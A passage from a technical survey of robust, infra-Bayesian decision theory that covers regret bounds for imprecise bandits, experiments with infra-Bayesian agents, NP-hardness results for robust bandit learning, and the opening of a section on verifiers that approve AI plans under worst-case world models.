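$$R_T = T\,V_{h^*} - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(x_t, y_t)\Big].$$

By the definition of regret, the expected average reward per round equals $V_{h^*} - R_T/T$. An upper bound on regret that grows more slowly than $T$ therefore guarantees that this average is at least $V_{h^*}$ in the long run.

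Suppose the bettor's class has two hypotheses, "the even bits are 0" and "the even bits are 1". The bettor can bet on 0 at the first even bit and switch permanently to 1 if that bet loses. Losing that first bet costs 2.10, the difference between winning 1.10 and losing 1. Regret never exceeds this amount, however long the game lasts and whatever the odd bits are.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) defines a class of hypotheses as *learnable* if some algorithm keeps regret over $T$ rounds below a constant times $T^p$, for some $p$ below 1, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Irreversible mistakes can make a class unlearnable. For example, a machine has one safe button and two risky ones. The safe button pays 0.5 a round. One risky button pays 1 in every later round and the other destroys the machine, and the two hypotheses in the class disagree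 about which is which. If the learner ever presses a risky button, it loses all later reward under one of the hypotheses. If it presses only the safe button, its regret is $0.5T$ under both. Choosing a risky button by a coin toss also gives an expected regret of about $0.5T$. No algorithm can therefore learn this class, and allowing partial hypotheses doesn't change that.

A modeller could merge the two hypotheses into one credal set that allows either button to be the destructive one. The maximin policy is then to press the safe button, which guarantees a reward of 0.5 with no regret, but the learner never finds out which button gives a reward of 1. The modeller's choice to put an uncertainty within one hypothesis or between several therefore determines whether the learner tries to resolve it. This dilemma does not arise in bandit theory, which assumes that every round starts afresh.

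Regret against $V_{h^*}$ is a weaker standard than the one used in *agnostic* learning, the usual treatment of non-realizable problems. Agnostic learning makes no assumption about the environment and compares the learner with the best strategy in a fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that agnostic guarantees are hard to get outside supervised learning, the fitting of predictions to labelled examples. Impossibility results are easy to prove when there are infinitely many strategies to compare against. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust MDPs in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the task. That result does not apply to regret against $V_{h^*}$.

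### Imprecise bandits

Kosoy (2024) proved the first regret bounds of this kind in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*. In one example, about traffic lights, residents of a neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The total number of residents who drive and the traffic on the crossing road each have a fixed, unknown average, but the split between beach and cinema is unpredictable and may respond to the lights.

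Suppose 600 residents drive each day, 300 people use the crossing road, and each light has a 60-second cycle. With 30 seconds of red in each direction, a driver waits 7.5 seconds per intersection on average. Residents pass one light and crossing drivers pass two, so the total wait is $600 \times 7.5 + 300 \times 15 = 9{,}000$ seconds, however the residents split between the beach and the cinema. If the city instead gives residents 20 seconds of red on the beach route and 40 on the cinema route, the total falls to 7,000 seconds when they all go to the beach but rises to 13,000 when they all go to the cinema. The equal setting has the best guarantee because its worst-case total is lowest. With 300 residents and 600 crossing drivers, the best guarantee would come from 48 seconds of red for the residents on each route. The learner therefore has to learn the numbers of residents and crossing drivers,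 but doesn't have to predict how the residents split.

Kosoy's theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Whether a distribution belongs to the credal set depends only on its expected outcome. Listing squares or higher powers as extra outcomes extends this to variances and other moments.
- The hypothesis constrains the expected outcome by linear *equations*, such as "the average total is 600", and not by inequalities.
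- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- A vector with a limited number of unknown parameters describes each hypothesis, and the equations are linear in those parameters.

The algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that the data have not ruled out. It selects the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to shrink the set substantially. It then discards the hypotheses that conflict with the average and selects again. The algorithm is thus optimistic when choosing between hypotheses but pessimistic when evaluating each one. If the selected hypothesis overstates the guaranteed value, either the outcomes contradict it or the learner receives that value anyway.

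With suitable settings, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\tilde{O}\Big(R\,S^{-1} D_Z^2\, D_W^{5/6} \sqrt{T} + D_Z^2\, C\Big),$$

where the symbol $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of parameters, $D_W$ is the number of independent equations, and $C$ is the difference between the largest and smallest reward. The number of arms does not appear and may be infinite. Because of the $\sqrt T$, a hundred times as many rounds cut the bound on the average loss per round to a tenth. No algorithm can improve on $\sqrt T$ in general, since ordinary linear bandits are a special case. If every wrongly optimistic hypothesis predicts outcomes at least some fixed distance from the true ones, regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

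The two remaining quantities are geometric. $S$, the *sine*, measures how steeply the equations cut the boundary of the possible outcomes. For example, if the possible average outcomes form a disc of radius 1, a hypothesis could be a horizontal line across it. The worst case is often at an end of the line, where it meets the edge of the disc. Moving the line by 0.01 shifts that end sideways by only 0.00005 if the line starts at the centre, but by about 0.058 if it starts 0.99 from the centre and moves inward. In the second case, a small error in learning the line becomes a large error in the guarantee. For a line at distance $d$ from the centre, $S$ is at least $\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which is 1 in the first case and about 0.14 in the second.

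$R$ measures how unevenly the arms reveal the unknown parameters. Appel and Kosoy describe it as a generalisation of the condition number, the standard measure of how strongly a matrix can magnify errors. If $R$ is large, an error that barely shows with one arm can matter a great deal with another.

Some dependence on both $R$ and $S$ is unavoidable. Kosoy constructs one family of problems in which regret must grow in proportion to $T$ once $R$ is about $T^{3/2}$. In another, where $S$ is about $1/T$ and the arms lie in $D$ dimensions, regret grows at least as fast as $T^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$, which is $T^{0.8}$ for $D = 11$. As $S$ approaches zero, the hypotheses in this second family turn into inequalities, which explains why hypotheses are restricted to equations. This restriction is awkward for safety work, where the natural hypothesis is often an inequality such as "this fails at most 5% of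 the time".

Both quantities are small in some natural problems. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. The probability of one symptom depends on the doses and an unknown trait of the patient, a second symptom is unpredictable, and the probability of a third depends on the first two. In this example, $S = 1$ and $R$ is at most 12.

The constants in the bound, however, are large. In an ordinary linear bandit with arms on a circle ($D_Z = 2$, $D_W = 1$, $R = 2$, $S = 1$ and $C = 2$), using the settings Kosoy suggests for finitely many outcomes, the explicit bound stays above $2T$, the most a learner could lose, for the first 160 million rounds. The theorem establishes how regret grows, but an engineer could not use it to certify a learner over a realistic number of trials.

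### Regret bounds for general decisions

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure and ask what makes any class of partial hypotheses learnable. To answer this, they adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues devised for ordinary hypotheses. A good learner either earns nearly as much reward as the true hypothesis guarantees or gains information that helps tell the hypotheses apart. The coefficient measures how far a learner can be forced to fall short of that guarantee while gaining little information.

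Partial hypotheses need a one-sided measure of conflict. Let $D$ be the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between two distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The distance from a set $\Psi$ to a set $\Phi$ is

$$D(\Psi \to \Phi) = \max_{\mu \in \Psi}\, \min_{\nu \in \Phi} D(\mu, \nu).$$

If the learner predicts heads with probability 0.6 and a hypothesis allows any probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the distance from the prediction to the hypothesis is 0, because tosses that fit the prediction can never refute the hypothesis. But the distance from the hypothesis to the prediction is positive.

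Now let $\bar M$ be the learner's current prediction for every action. The coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(\bar M) = \min_{p}\, \max_{\mu} \Big\{ E\big[V_M - v_{\bar M}(a)\big] \;:\; E\big[D^2(\bar M(a) \to M(a))\big] \le \varepsilon^2 \Big\}.$$

The learner picks a distribution $p$ over actions $a$. An opponent assigns hypotheses $M$ weights $\mu$ that sum to at most 1. The opponent wants hypotheses that imply a much higher reward than the learner expects, but they must be hard to distinguish from the learner's prediction under the actions it takes. The largest value of the coefficient over all predictions determines the regret bound.

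If the coefficient shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, not counting the regret that comes from forming the predictions. If it shrinks as $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, the upper bound on regret is $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is $T^{1/2}$, so the theory does not determine the exact rate. A class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$ and good enough predictions are available, and unlearnable if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

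The predictions come from an imaginary betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. The bettor for a true hypothesis profits on average whenever the odds conflict with it. No bettor can own more than the total wealth, so the conflict cannot go on for long. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total squared distance from the predictions to a true hypothesis is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$, where $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of hypotheses. At $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and 19 for a million.

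A learner can agree with a true hypothesis and still overestimate its reward. Suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's average reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8 in every round. A learner that keeps predicting 0.9 never conflicts with the hypothesis, but its prediction is always too high. The market therefore also includes a pessimistic bettor who profits when rewards fall short of the predictions, which limits the total overestimate over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt T$.

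For linear imprecise bandits with finitely many actions and outcomes, the new theory improves the dependence on the parameters from $D_Z^2$ to $D_Z$. It also covers robust MDPs that the learner meets in episodes, each starting from the same state. With $n$ states, $k$ actions and $L$ steps per episode, the regret over $T$ episodes is at most

$$\tilde{O}\big(L\sqrt{n^3 k\, T}\big).$$

Here the credal sets may be any closed convex sets, including those defined by inequalities. The bound assumes that, from any point in an episode, nature can keep the expected remaining reward at or below 1. The best earlier bound grew as $T^{2/3}$ but depended less on the number of states. Ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor of $L$ due to different assumptions about rewards, the new bound is smaller only after about $n^7 k$ episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. Appel and Kosoy do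 not claim that their algorithms run efficiently.

### The 2026 agents

Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agents, which store beliefs as the affine measures described in the last section. In their main test, the agent chooses between two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing which is which. In a "safe" world, these are the only payoffs. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also carries a small chance of a reward of −1,000. The reported regrets imply that this chance was 1% per pull and that each run lasted 100 pulls.

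The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no such probability and evaluated each arm by its value in the worse of the two kinds of world, though it used an ordinary prior over which arm gives more reward. "Greedy" agents take the arm with the highest value. *Thompson sampling* draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and takes the best arm under that hypothesis.

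| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 64.5% | 595.2 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the Bayesian agent with the badly wrong prior ended in catastrophe in about two-thirds of runs, while the one with the correct prior tied with the infra-Bayesian agent. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to a regret of 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100 at a loss of 0.4 each. The agent learned which arm had the higher reward and then avoided it, because in a risky world that arm would be the trap.

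How much this favours infra-Bayesianism depends on the prior. In a risky world, each pull of the trapped arm loses 10 on average to catastrophes. If a Bayesian gives "risky" a probability $w$, it values the trapped arm at $0.7 - 10w$ and the other at 0.3, so it avoids the trap whenever $w$ is above 0.04. The agents that failed started with $w$ at 0.01 when the true probability was 0.99. A designer who had no idea and chose 0.5 would have produced an agent that started out as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The experiment shows that a worst-case evaluation removes the need to get $w$ on the right side of 0.04. It doesn't test non-realizability, because every agent had the true kind of world among its hypotheses.

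A simpler test used two arms whose success probabilities could change every round within known intervals. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the arm with the higher lower bound and had lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents started out certain that the success probabilities were at one corner of the allowed region. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would have chosen the same arm as the infra-Bayesian agent.

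The agents in this work handle only finitely many outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and decisions without a changing state. Their regret still grows in proportion to time, unlike in the theorems above. Extending the work to continuous states, large hypothesis classes and neural networks remains an open problem.

### Opponents that predict the learner

A predictor that can simulate the learner is an extreme case of an environment too complex for the learner to model. Gelb illustrates the danger with two yes-or-no questions, each with a 1/2 probability of yes. A predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins 1.10 and a wrong one loses 1. Bob, a Bayesian, plans to answer yes to either question and assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to the answers, so he expects to gain 0.05. But he is right about both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one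 that he gets wrong, so his true expected result is $0.25 \times 1.10 - 0.75 = -0.475$.

Ingrid is an infra-Bayesian whose credal set includes every possible relation between Omega's choice and the answers, so she refuses to play. As in the coin and die puzzle, a Bayesian who modelled the predictor would also refuse, and either player could profit by using a private coin.

In *Newcomb's problem*, before the player chooses, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. The player can also take an open box containing a small sum. Taking both always adds the small sum, but players who take both usually find the closed box empty. Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it can cause, so it recommends taking both.

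Aryal and colleagues used 10 for the closed box and 1 for the open one. If the player takes only the closed box with probability $p$, and the predictor has accuracy $a$ between 0.5 and 1, the expected reward is

$$10\,\big[\,p(2a-1) + 1 - a\,\big] + (1-p).$$

At an accuracy of 0.9, taking one box yields an expected reward of 9 and taking both yields 2. Taking one box is better whenever the accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly at every accuracy tested. It succeeded because its hypothesis maps whole policies to outcomes, so the prediction can depend on the policy. Worst-case reasoning did not affect the result, since the agent knew the rewards and the accuracy exactly and had nothing to learn. An agent that simply maximises expected reward would make the same choices if it evaluated policies with the same model.

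### Does the class still need a true hypothesis?

Every theorem in this section assumes that the class contains a true hypothesis. This is arguably still a realizability assumption, but it is much easier to supply a partial truth than a full description of the environment. For example, "the even bits are 0" is true of infinitely many sequences that the learner could never compute. Several hypotheses of different strength can also be true at once, and a designer can always add the hypothesis that anything may happen, which cannot be false.

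That last addition also shows the limit of the reply. If "anything may happen" is the only true hypothesis in the class, the most that can be guaranteed is the lowest possible reward, so even a learner that does nothing sensible has no regret. The class has to contain a true hypothesis strong enough to be useful, and no theorem provides one. Some sceptics suspect that useful true hypotheses about a city or a market would need to be almost as detailed as full descriptions. Nobody has yet tested this on a realistic task.

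Rare exceptions are a particular problem. If one even bit in a million is 1, the hypothesis "the even bits are 0" is false, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. Weakening the hypothesis to "each even bit is 0 with probability at least 0.99" covers random exceptions but lowers the guaranteed winnings per even bit from 1.10 to 1.079. The weaker hypothesis does not cover a programmed exception, because nature's distribution must lie in the credal set in every round, and a bit that is certain to be 1 violates that.

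### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

A more specific objection to maximin is that a learner that plans for the worst case will never benefit from a favourable environment. The theorems partly resolve this, because an algorithm with low regret under every hypothesis in the class achieves, in the long run, at least the value of the most favourable true hypothesis.

The bettor's pessimism applies only to what no surviving hypothesis rules out. If we add a third hypothesis, "all the bits are 0", whose value is 1.10 per bit, the bettor can also bet on 0 at the odd bits until such a bet loses. If all the bits are 0, the bettor wins every time. Otherwise, it loses at most 1 more than it would by passing on the odd bits.

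The trap bandit shows a limit of this answer. In that example, "safe" and "risky" belonged to one credal set, so the agent had no reason to find out which was true. If they were separate hypotheses, a learner would have to test the higher-reward arm. Even 100 harmless pulls would be weak evidence of safety, because a trapped arm produces such a run 37% of the time. In a risky world, the test would probably cause the catastrophe it was meant to rule out. A learner can run such a test and still have low regret, since the loss happens once and the rewards continue, but the test may violate a safety requirement.

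Another objection is that infra-Bayesian agents can put a prior over hypotheses but not over the distributions inside each hypothesis. If the evidence is too weak to justify probabilities over the distributions, it is not obvious why it should justify them over the hypotheses. The regret bounds of Kosoy and of Appel and Kosoy avoid this objection because they hold for each hypothesis in the class and don't need a prior that anyone believes. When a prior is used, its defenders treat it as a way to demand less of the learner when the true hypothesis is complicated. The weights then set how much regret is tolerable under each hypothesis, and a reviewer can question whether those amounts are acceptable.

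## Which credal learning problems can be solved in polynomial time

The regret bounds in the last section limit how much reward a learner loses and how many rounds of data it needs, but not how much computation it uses before each choice. Whether such a learner is practical also depends on how long it takes to solve two problems. The *planning* problem is to find the best action when the true hypothesis is known, and the *learning* problem is to find good actions from data.

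*On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs an ordinary bandit problem, without credal sets, that takes little data to learn but is computationally hard. The reward of one special action encodes a logical formula. A particular solution of the formula is itself an action, and its reward identifies the action with reward 1, if there is one. A learner with unlimited time needs only two rounds of data, because it can play the special action, solve the formula and then play the solution. Planning is also easy, because anyone who knows the reward function can quickly find its maximum. But no polynomial-time learner can find the best action in every case unless RP = NP, which would give every problem in NP an efficient randomised algorithm.

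Kosoy acknowledged that the first analysis of imprecise bandits "ignored computational complexity". In a later comment on that work, published with the post *linear infra bayesian bandits*, Kosoy guessed that no efficient algorithm was known mainly because nobody had yet taken the time to find one. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case and proved that several small extensions of that case are NP-hard. They call the general problem *robust bandits*.

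They count a learner as efficient if its computing time is polynomial in the problem size and the number of rounds $T$, and its regret is at most a polynomial in the problem size times $T^{1-\alpha}$, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$. Requiring only that regret grow more slowly than $T$ would not be enough, because an exponential-time learner could then qualify by postponing its long computations until enough rounds had passed for its computing time to be polynomial in $T$.

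### Linear robust bandits

The game is the imprecise bandit from the last section, with arms $x$ and outcomes $y$. In the linear case, the arms form a ball and so do the outcomes, each in any number of dimensions. The reward is $a^\top x + b^\top y$, with known $a$ and $b$. A hypothesis is a list of linear equations for the *mean* outcome:

$$Cy + Bx + d = 0.$$

The learner does not know $B$, $C$ or $d$. Nature may use any distribution whose mean satisfies the equations.

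Suppose a machine has one dial, with settings $x$ from −1 to 1. Each outcome is a pressure and a profit, scaled so that the pair lies in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is the profit. The true hypothesis is that the mean pressure is $0.5x + 0.3$. At setting 1 the mean pressure is 0.8, so the mean profit can be anything from −0.6 to 0.6. At setting 0 the mean pressure is 0.3, and the mean profit can fall to −0.95. The best guarantee is −0.6, at setting 1, but a learner that doesn't know the numbers 0.5 and 0.3 has to discover which setting gives it.

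The equations must also not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball because, as in the last section, a small error near a tangent becomes a large error in the guarantee. For example, if an equation required the mean pressure at some setting to be exactly 1, the guaranteed profit would be 0, but an average outcome with pressure 0.99 and profit −0.14 would miss the equation by only 0.01.

Formally, let $K(x)$ be the part of the ball $D$ that satisfies the equations. Every solution $p$ outside the ball must satisfy

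$$\mathrm{dist}(p, D) \ge S \cdot \mathrm{dist}(p, K(x))$$

for some fixed $S$ above 0, the *sine* from the last section. In the dial example $S$ is 0.6. The main term of the regret bound grows with $(1 + 1/S)^2$, which is about 7 here and would be 121 at $S = 0.1$. The learner doesn't need to know $S$.

### A learner that works in blocks

The first of Kosoy and Pathak's two learners combines each arm and outcome into one vector, $w = (1, x, y)$. The true equations confine the mean vectors to a flat subspace, and the learner records which part of that subspace nature has used so far. The record is an ellipsoid, which starts as a tiny ball around the origin. The learner divides the rounds into blocks of length $n$ and follows the same steps in each:

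1. If the ellipsoid contains no outcome at all for some arm, choose that arm.
2. Otherwise, find the lowest reward among the outcomes that the ellipsoid contains for each arm, and choose the arm for which this is highest.
3. Play the chosen arm for the whole block and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it.

This learner is optimistic because it considers only outcomes like those nature has already produced. Suppose the mean profit at setting 1 has always been 0.6 and the other settings have produced slightly less. The learner values setting 1 at about 0.6 and keeps playing it. If nature then switches to a mean profit of −0.6, that block's average lies outside the ellipsoid, so the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and its value for setting 1 falls to −0.6 or slightly below. If nature never switches, the learner never finds out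 how bad setting 1 could be, but it earns an average of 0.6 a round.

One of the two sources of regret is blocks whose average was a surprise. In such a block, the learner may lose as much as the reward range allows in every round, so the block's regret can be proportional to $n$. The number of these blocks grows only with the logarithm of $n$, because each enlargement multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by at least 1.4 and the volume is bounded.

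In a block without a surprise, the average reward is at least what the learner expected, which is close to the true guarantee or above it. The shortfall is about $1/\sqrt n$, the typical error of an average of $n$ noisy outcomes. Over at most $T$ rounds this adds up to $T/\sqrt n$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is therefore

$$n + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Longer blocks reduce the noise but increase the regret from each surprise. The two terms are equal at $n = T^{2/3}$, which gives regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, the blocks are 10,000 rounds long and the regret is of order 10,000.

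### Stopping a block early

If nature changes its behaviour at the start of a block, the first learner wastes rounds by playing the same arm until the block ends, even though a few hundred outcomes may be enough to show that the ellipsoid is too small. Its score for each arm also leaves out all outcomes outside the ellipsoid, even those close to it.

The second learner replaces this sharp boundary with a penalty. Let $p(x,y)$ be the squared distance of $(1,x,y)$ from the origin, measured so that it equals 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid. The score of an arm is

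$$U(x) = \min_{y \in D} \big[\, r(x,y) + \lambda\, p(x,y) \,\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward. Every outcome in the ball now counts, but an unfamiliar one has to be very bad to lower the score. The learner plays the arm with the highest score and recomputes the average outcome $\bar y$ after every round. It ends the block as soon as the number of rounds in the block times $p(x, \bar y)$ reaches 1. A large surprise therefore ends a block after a few rounds, while a small one lets it run on. When the learner updates the ellipsoid, it gives the average from a longer block more weight, because that average is less noisy.

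With this rule, a block of $n$ rounds has regret at most about $\lambda + n/\lambda$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. There are still only about $\log T$ blocks, so the total regret is at most about $\lambda + T/\lambda$. Setting $\lambda = \sqrt T$ gives regret of order $\sqrt T$, which matches the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found this improvement, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes on the slower learner.

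For a million rounds, the order of the regret falls from 10,000 to 1,000, or from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. Halving the regret per round takes four times as many rounds for the faster learner and eight times as many for the slower one.

These figures leave out large constants. In the dial example, rewards run from −1 to 1, so no learner can lose more than $2T$ over $T$ rounds. The explicit bound for the faster learner stays above $2T$ until about half a trillion rounds. The learner may do much better than its bound, but the paper contains no experiments that test this.

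### Choosing the arm in polynomial time

Both learners must repeatedly find the arm with the best worst case. For a fixed arm, finding the worst outcome is easy because the problem is convex. Searching over all the arms is difficult because a ball contains infinitely many, each with its own worst outcome.

*Duality* turns the inner minimum into a maximum. In the first learner, the worst outcome must lie in both the ball and the ellipsoid. Imagine one copy of the outcome that only has to lie in the ball and another that only has to lie in the ellipsoid, with a vector of prices $z$ for any difference between them. For fixed prices, each copy has a simple formula for its minimum. The sum of the two minima can never exceed the true worst case, and the best choice of prices makes them equal. If the matrix $Q$ describes the ellipsoid as the vectors with $w^\top Q^{-1} w \le 1$, the score of an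 arm becomes

$$a^\top x + \sup_{z} \Big[ z_0 + z_X^\top x - \sqrt{z^\top Q z} - \|b + z_D\| \Big],$$

where $z_0$, $z_X$ and $z_D$ are the prices for the three parts of $(1,x,y)$. The learner can now maximise over the arm and the prices together. The penalised score has a similar formula.

The term $z_X^\top x$ multiplies two unknowns, so an ordinary hill-climbing method could get stuck at a point that is not the maximum. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the problem so that the objective and all the constraints are quadratic, then apply a theorem by Daniel Bienstock. This theorem gives a polynomial-time method for such problems when the number of constraints is fixed and one of them confines all the unknowns to an ellipsoid. The faster learner needs six constraints and the slower one nine, in any number of dimensions. The method's answer is approximate, but an error of $1/T$ in each round adds at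 most 1 to the total regret.

This argument depends on using balls. A single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any number of dimensions, but a cube in $n$ dimensions has $2n$ sides and needs an inequality for each, so Bienstock's theorem no longer applies. The hardness results show that no other method can solve the problem for cubes in polynomial time in general.

### Where learning becomes hard

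Most of the hardness proofs concern planning. They carry over to learning because anyone who knows the hypothesis can run a learner in a simulated game where each arm it plays gets the worst outcome the hypothesis allows. If the learner has low regret, most of the arms it plays over enough rounds are nearly optimal, so an arm from a randomly chosen round probably is too. An efficient learner can therefore be used to plan efficiently, so where planning is NP-hard, efficient learning is also infeasible.

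The table shows the cases that Kosoy and Pathak settle. A *simplex* is the set of lists of a given length whose entries are non-negative and add up to 1, such as a triangle or tetrahedron. A *polytope* is any bounded convex shape with flat sides. "Hard" means that an efficient method for that case would give every problem in NP an efficient, possibly randomised, algorithm.

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Planning | Learning |
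|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Simplex | Ball | linear | polynomial | polynomial |
| Ball | Simplex | linear | hard | hard |
| Polytope | Ball | linear | hard | hard |
| Ball | Ball | trilinear | hard | hard |
| Sets of $k$ items | Polytope | linear | polynomial | hard |

The result for outcomes in a simplex is the most awkward for applications. If each round ends in one of finitely many ways, the mean outcome is a list of probabilities, which is a point in a simplex. The proof uses MAX-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An arm assigns a number to each link, and the hypothesis turns these into a number for each node. The lowest reward nature can give is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the node numbers. To maximise that sum, the learner in effect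 has to choose a plus or minus sign for each node, which divides the nodes into two groups.

The problem is easier when the set of arms is a simplex. An arm inside the simplex is never better than a random choice among the corners with the same average, because averaging nature's responses to the corners gives a response it could have made to the inner arm. The learner therefore needs to consider only the corners, of which a $d$-dimensional simplex has $d+1$. It can run Exp3, a standard algorithm that shifts its choices towards arms that have given high rewards and has a guarantee even against an adversary. Over $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $\sqrt{dT}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, or about 3,000 for ten corners and a million rounds.

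*Arms in a general polytope.* A polytope can have far more corners than sides. A 30-dimensional cube, for example, has 60 sides and more than a billion corners. In the proof, each corner of the cube represents one way to divide a network, and the best corner represents the largest cut.

Trilinear constraints allow the arm to multiply the outcome, whereas in the linear case the arm only shifts the equations. A chain of trilinear constraints can make parts of the outcome proportional to products of three arm coordinates. Finding the best arm then gives the size of the largest *clique* in a graph, which is a group of nodes that are all linked to one another.

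In this construction, every hypothesis in the class gives the same single mean outcome for each arm. Nature therefore has no real choice and the learner needs no data, but finding the best arm is still NP-hard. The constraints also satisfy the assumptions of Kosoy's earlier $\sqrt T$ regret bound. Kosoy guessed that anyone who looked for an efficient algorithm would find one. That was right for balls with linear constraints, but it cannot be right for the whole class that the earlier bound covers unless NP problems can be solved efficiently, which most computer scientists doubt.

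None of these proofs relies on nearly tangent equations. $S$ is at least 1/2 in the polytope and trilinear constructions, and it shrinks only slowly as the network grows in the simplex construction.

### Easy planning does not make learning easy

Most of the proofs rely on planning, but the last row of the table shows that a fast planner is not enough for fast learning. In that example, each arm and each hypothesis is a set of $k$ nodes out of $n$. Under the hypothesis $U$, every pair of nodes inside $U$ is certain to score 1, while nature chooses the scores of all the other pairs. The reward of an arm is the average score of the pairs inside it. Planning is trivial because the best arm under $U$ is $U$ itself.

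Suppose nature picks a network and gives the same outcome every round, with a score of 1 for each linked pair and 0 for every other pair. If $U$ is a clique in the network, these outcomes are consistent with the hypothesis $U$. The learner sees the whole network after one round, and later rounds add no information. To keep its regret low, it must play a clique of size $k$, so it has to solve the clique problem.

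With 60 nodes and $k = 10$, there are about 75 billion candidate sets. An arm that is not a clique contains at least one unlinked pair out of 45, so it loses at least 1/45 of the reward each round. The planner can't help because it takes a hypothesis as input, and finding one that fits the data is the hard part. In Brukhim and colleagues' example, finding a reward function that fits the data is easy, but the problem is still hard because the fitted function may have a different best action from the true one.

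Kosoy and Pathak leave open which natural tools, in addition to a fast planner, would guarantee an efficient learner. The example lies outside their linear case because its reward multiplies arm coordinates by outcome coordinates and its set of arms is finite.

### Worst-case hardness and practical problems

An NP-hardness proof shows that no efficient algorithm is likely to handle *every* problem in a class, but a particular engineer's problem may still be quick to solve. For example, a computer can try all 524,288 ways of dividing a 20-node network into two groups.

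The proofs also cover only learners whose average loss shrinks towards zero, and a designer may accept a weaker standard. For MAX-CUT, a polynomial-time method by Goemans and Williamson finds a cut at least 87.8% as large as the best one. In the simplex construction, the guaranteed reward of the corresponding arm grows with the square root of the cut's size, so it is at least 93.7% of the best guarantee. A planner that always accepted such an arm could lose up to 6.3% of the best guarantee every round, so its regret could grow in proportion to $T$. It would not meet Kosoy and Pathak's definition of efficiency, though it might still be good enough for the designer.

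Checking an arm is much easier than finding the best one. In all of these constructions, anyone who knows the hypothesis can compute an arm's worst case in polynomial time, at least to any accuracy they need. They can therefore check whether the arm a system proposes meets a safety requirement that sets a minimum guaranteed reward, even if nobody can tell whether a better arm exists.

If the outcomes lie in a simplex, an engineer could also enclose it in a ball and run the efficient learner, provided the equations are not close to tangent to the ball. The guarantee would still hold, because the ball only adds to the outcomes nature can produce, but it could be very loose. For example, with ten possible results, the smallest ball around the simplex contains points where one result has a "probability" of −0.8.

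### Environments with memory

A robot's actions affect the situation it faces next, which a bandit doesn't model. The natural next model is therefore an episodic robust MDP, where the backward pass from an earlier section makes planning easy for rectangular sets. Treating each whole-episode policy as a bandit arm would give far too many arms. With 10 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, policies that pick one action for each state and step.

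Appel and Kosoy's regret bound for this setting shows that the amount of data is not the obstacle. They left open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves regret of order $\sqrt T$ with only a polynomial dependence on the numbers of states, actions and steps. Kosoy and Pathak suggest that their techniques might help answer this question, but they do not try this.

A polynomial-time algorithm with $\sqrt T$ regret exists for a closely related kind of two-player game, but it assumes that the learner sees which action its opponent took. In a robust MDP, the learner would have to observe which distribution nature chose, whereas a real robot observes only the state it ends up in.

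## Using a worst-case bound to approve an AI system's plan

Checking a plan is often easier than finding one, so one program can search for plans by any method while another decides which to allow. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) bases a safety proposal on this division of labour. A *Guaranteed Safe AI* system comes with a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a *verifier* that checks whether the system's policy meets the specification in that model.

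Their formal definition lets the world model return a credal set for each state and action. For example, it can allow a whole class of behaviours for each person near a robot, since a model of people that is both readable and accurate may be out of reach. The verifier must then check the specification for every behaviour in the class. If the specification limits the probability of some harm, a policy $\pi$ passes only if

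$$\overline{P}_\pi(\text{harm}) = \max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} P_{\pi,m}(\text{harm}) < \tau,$$

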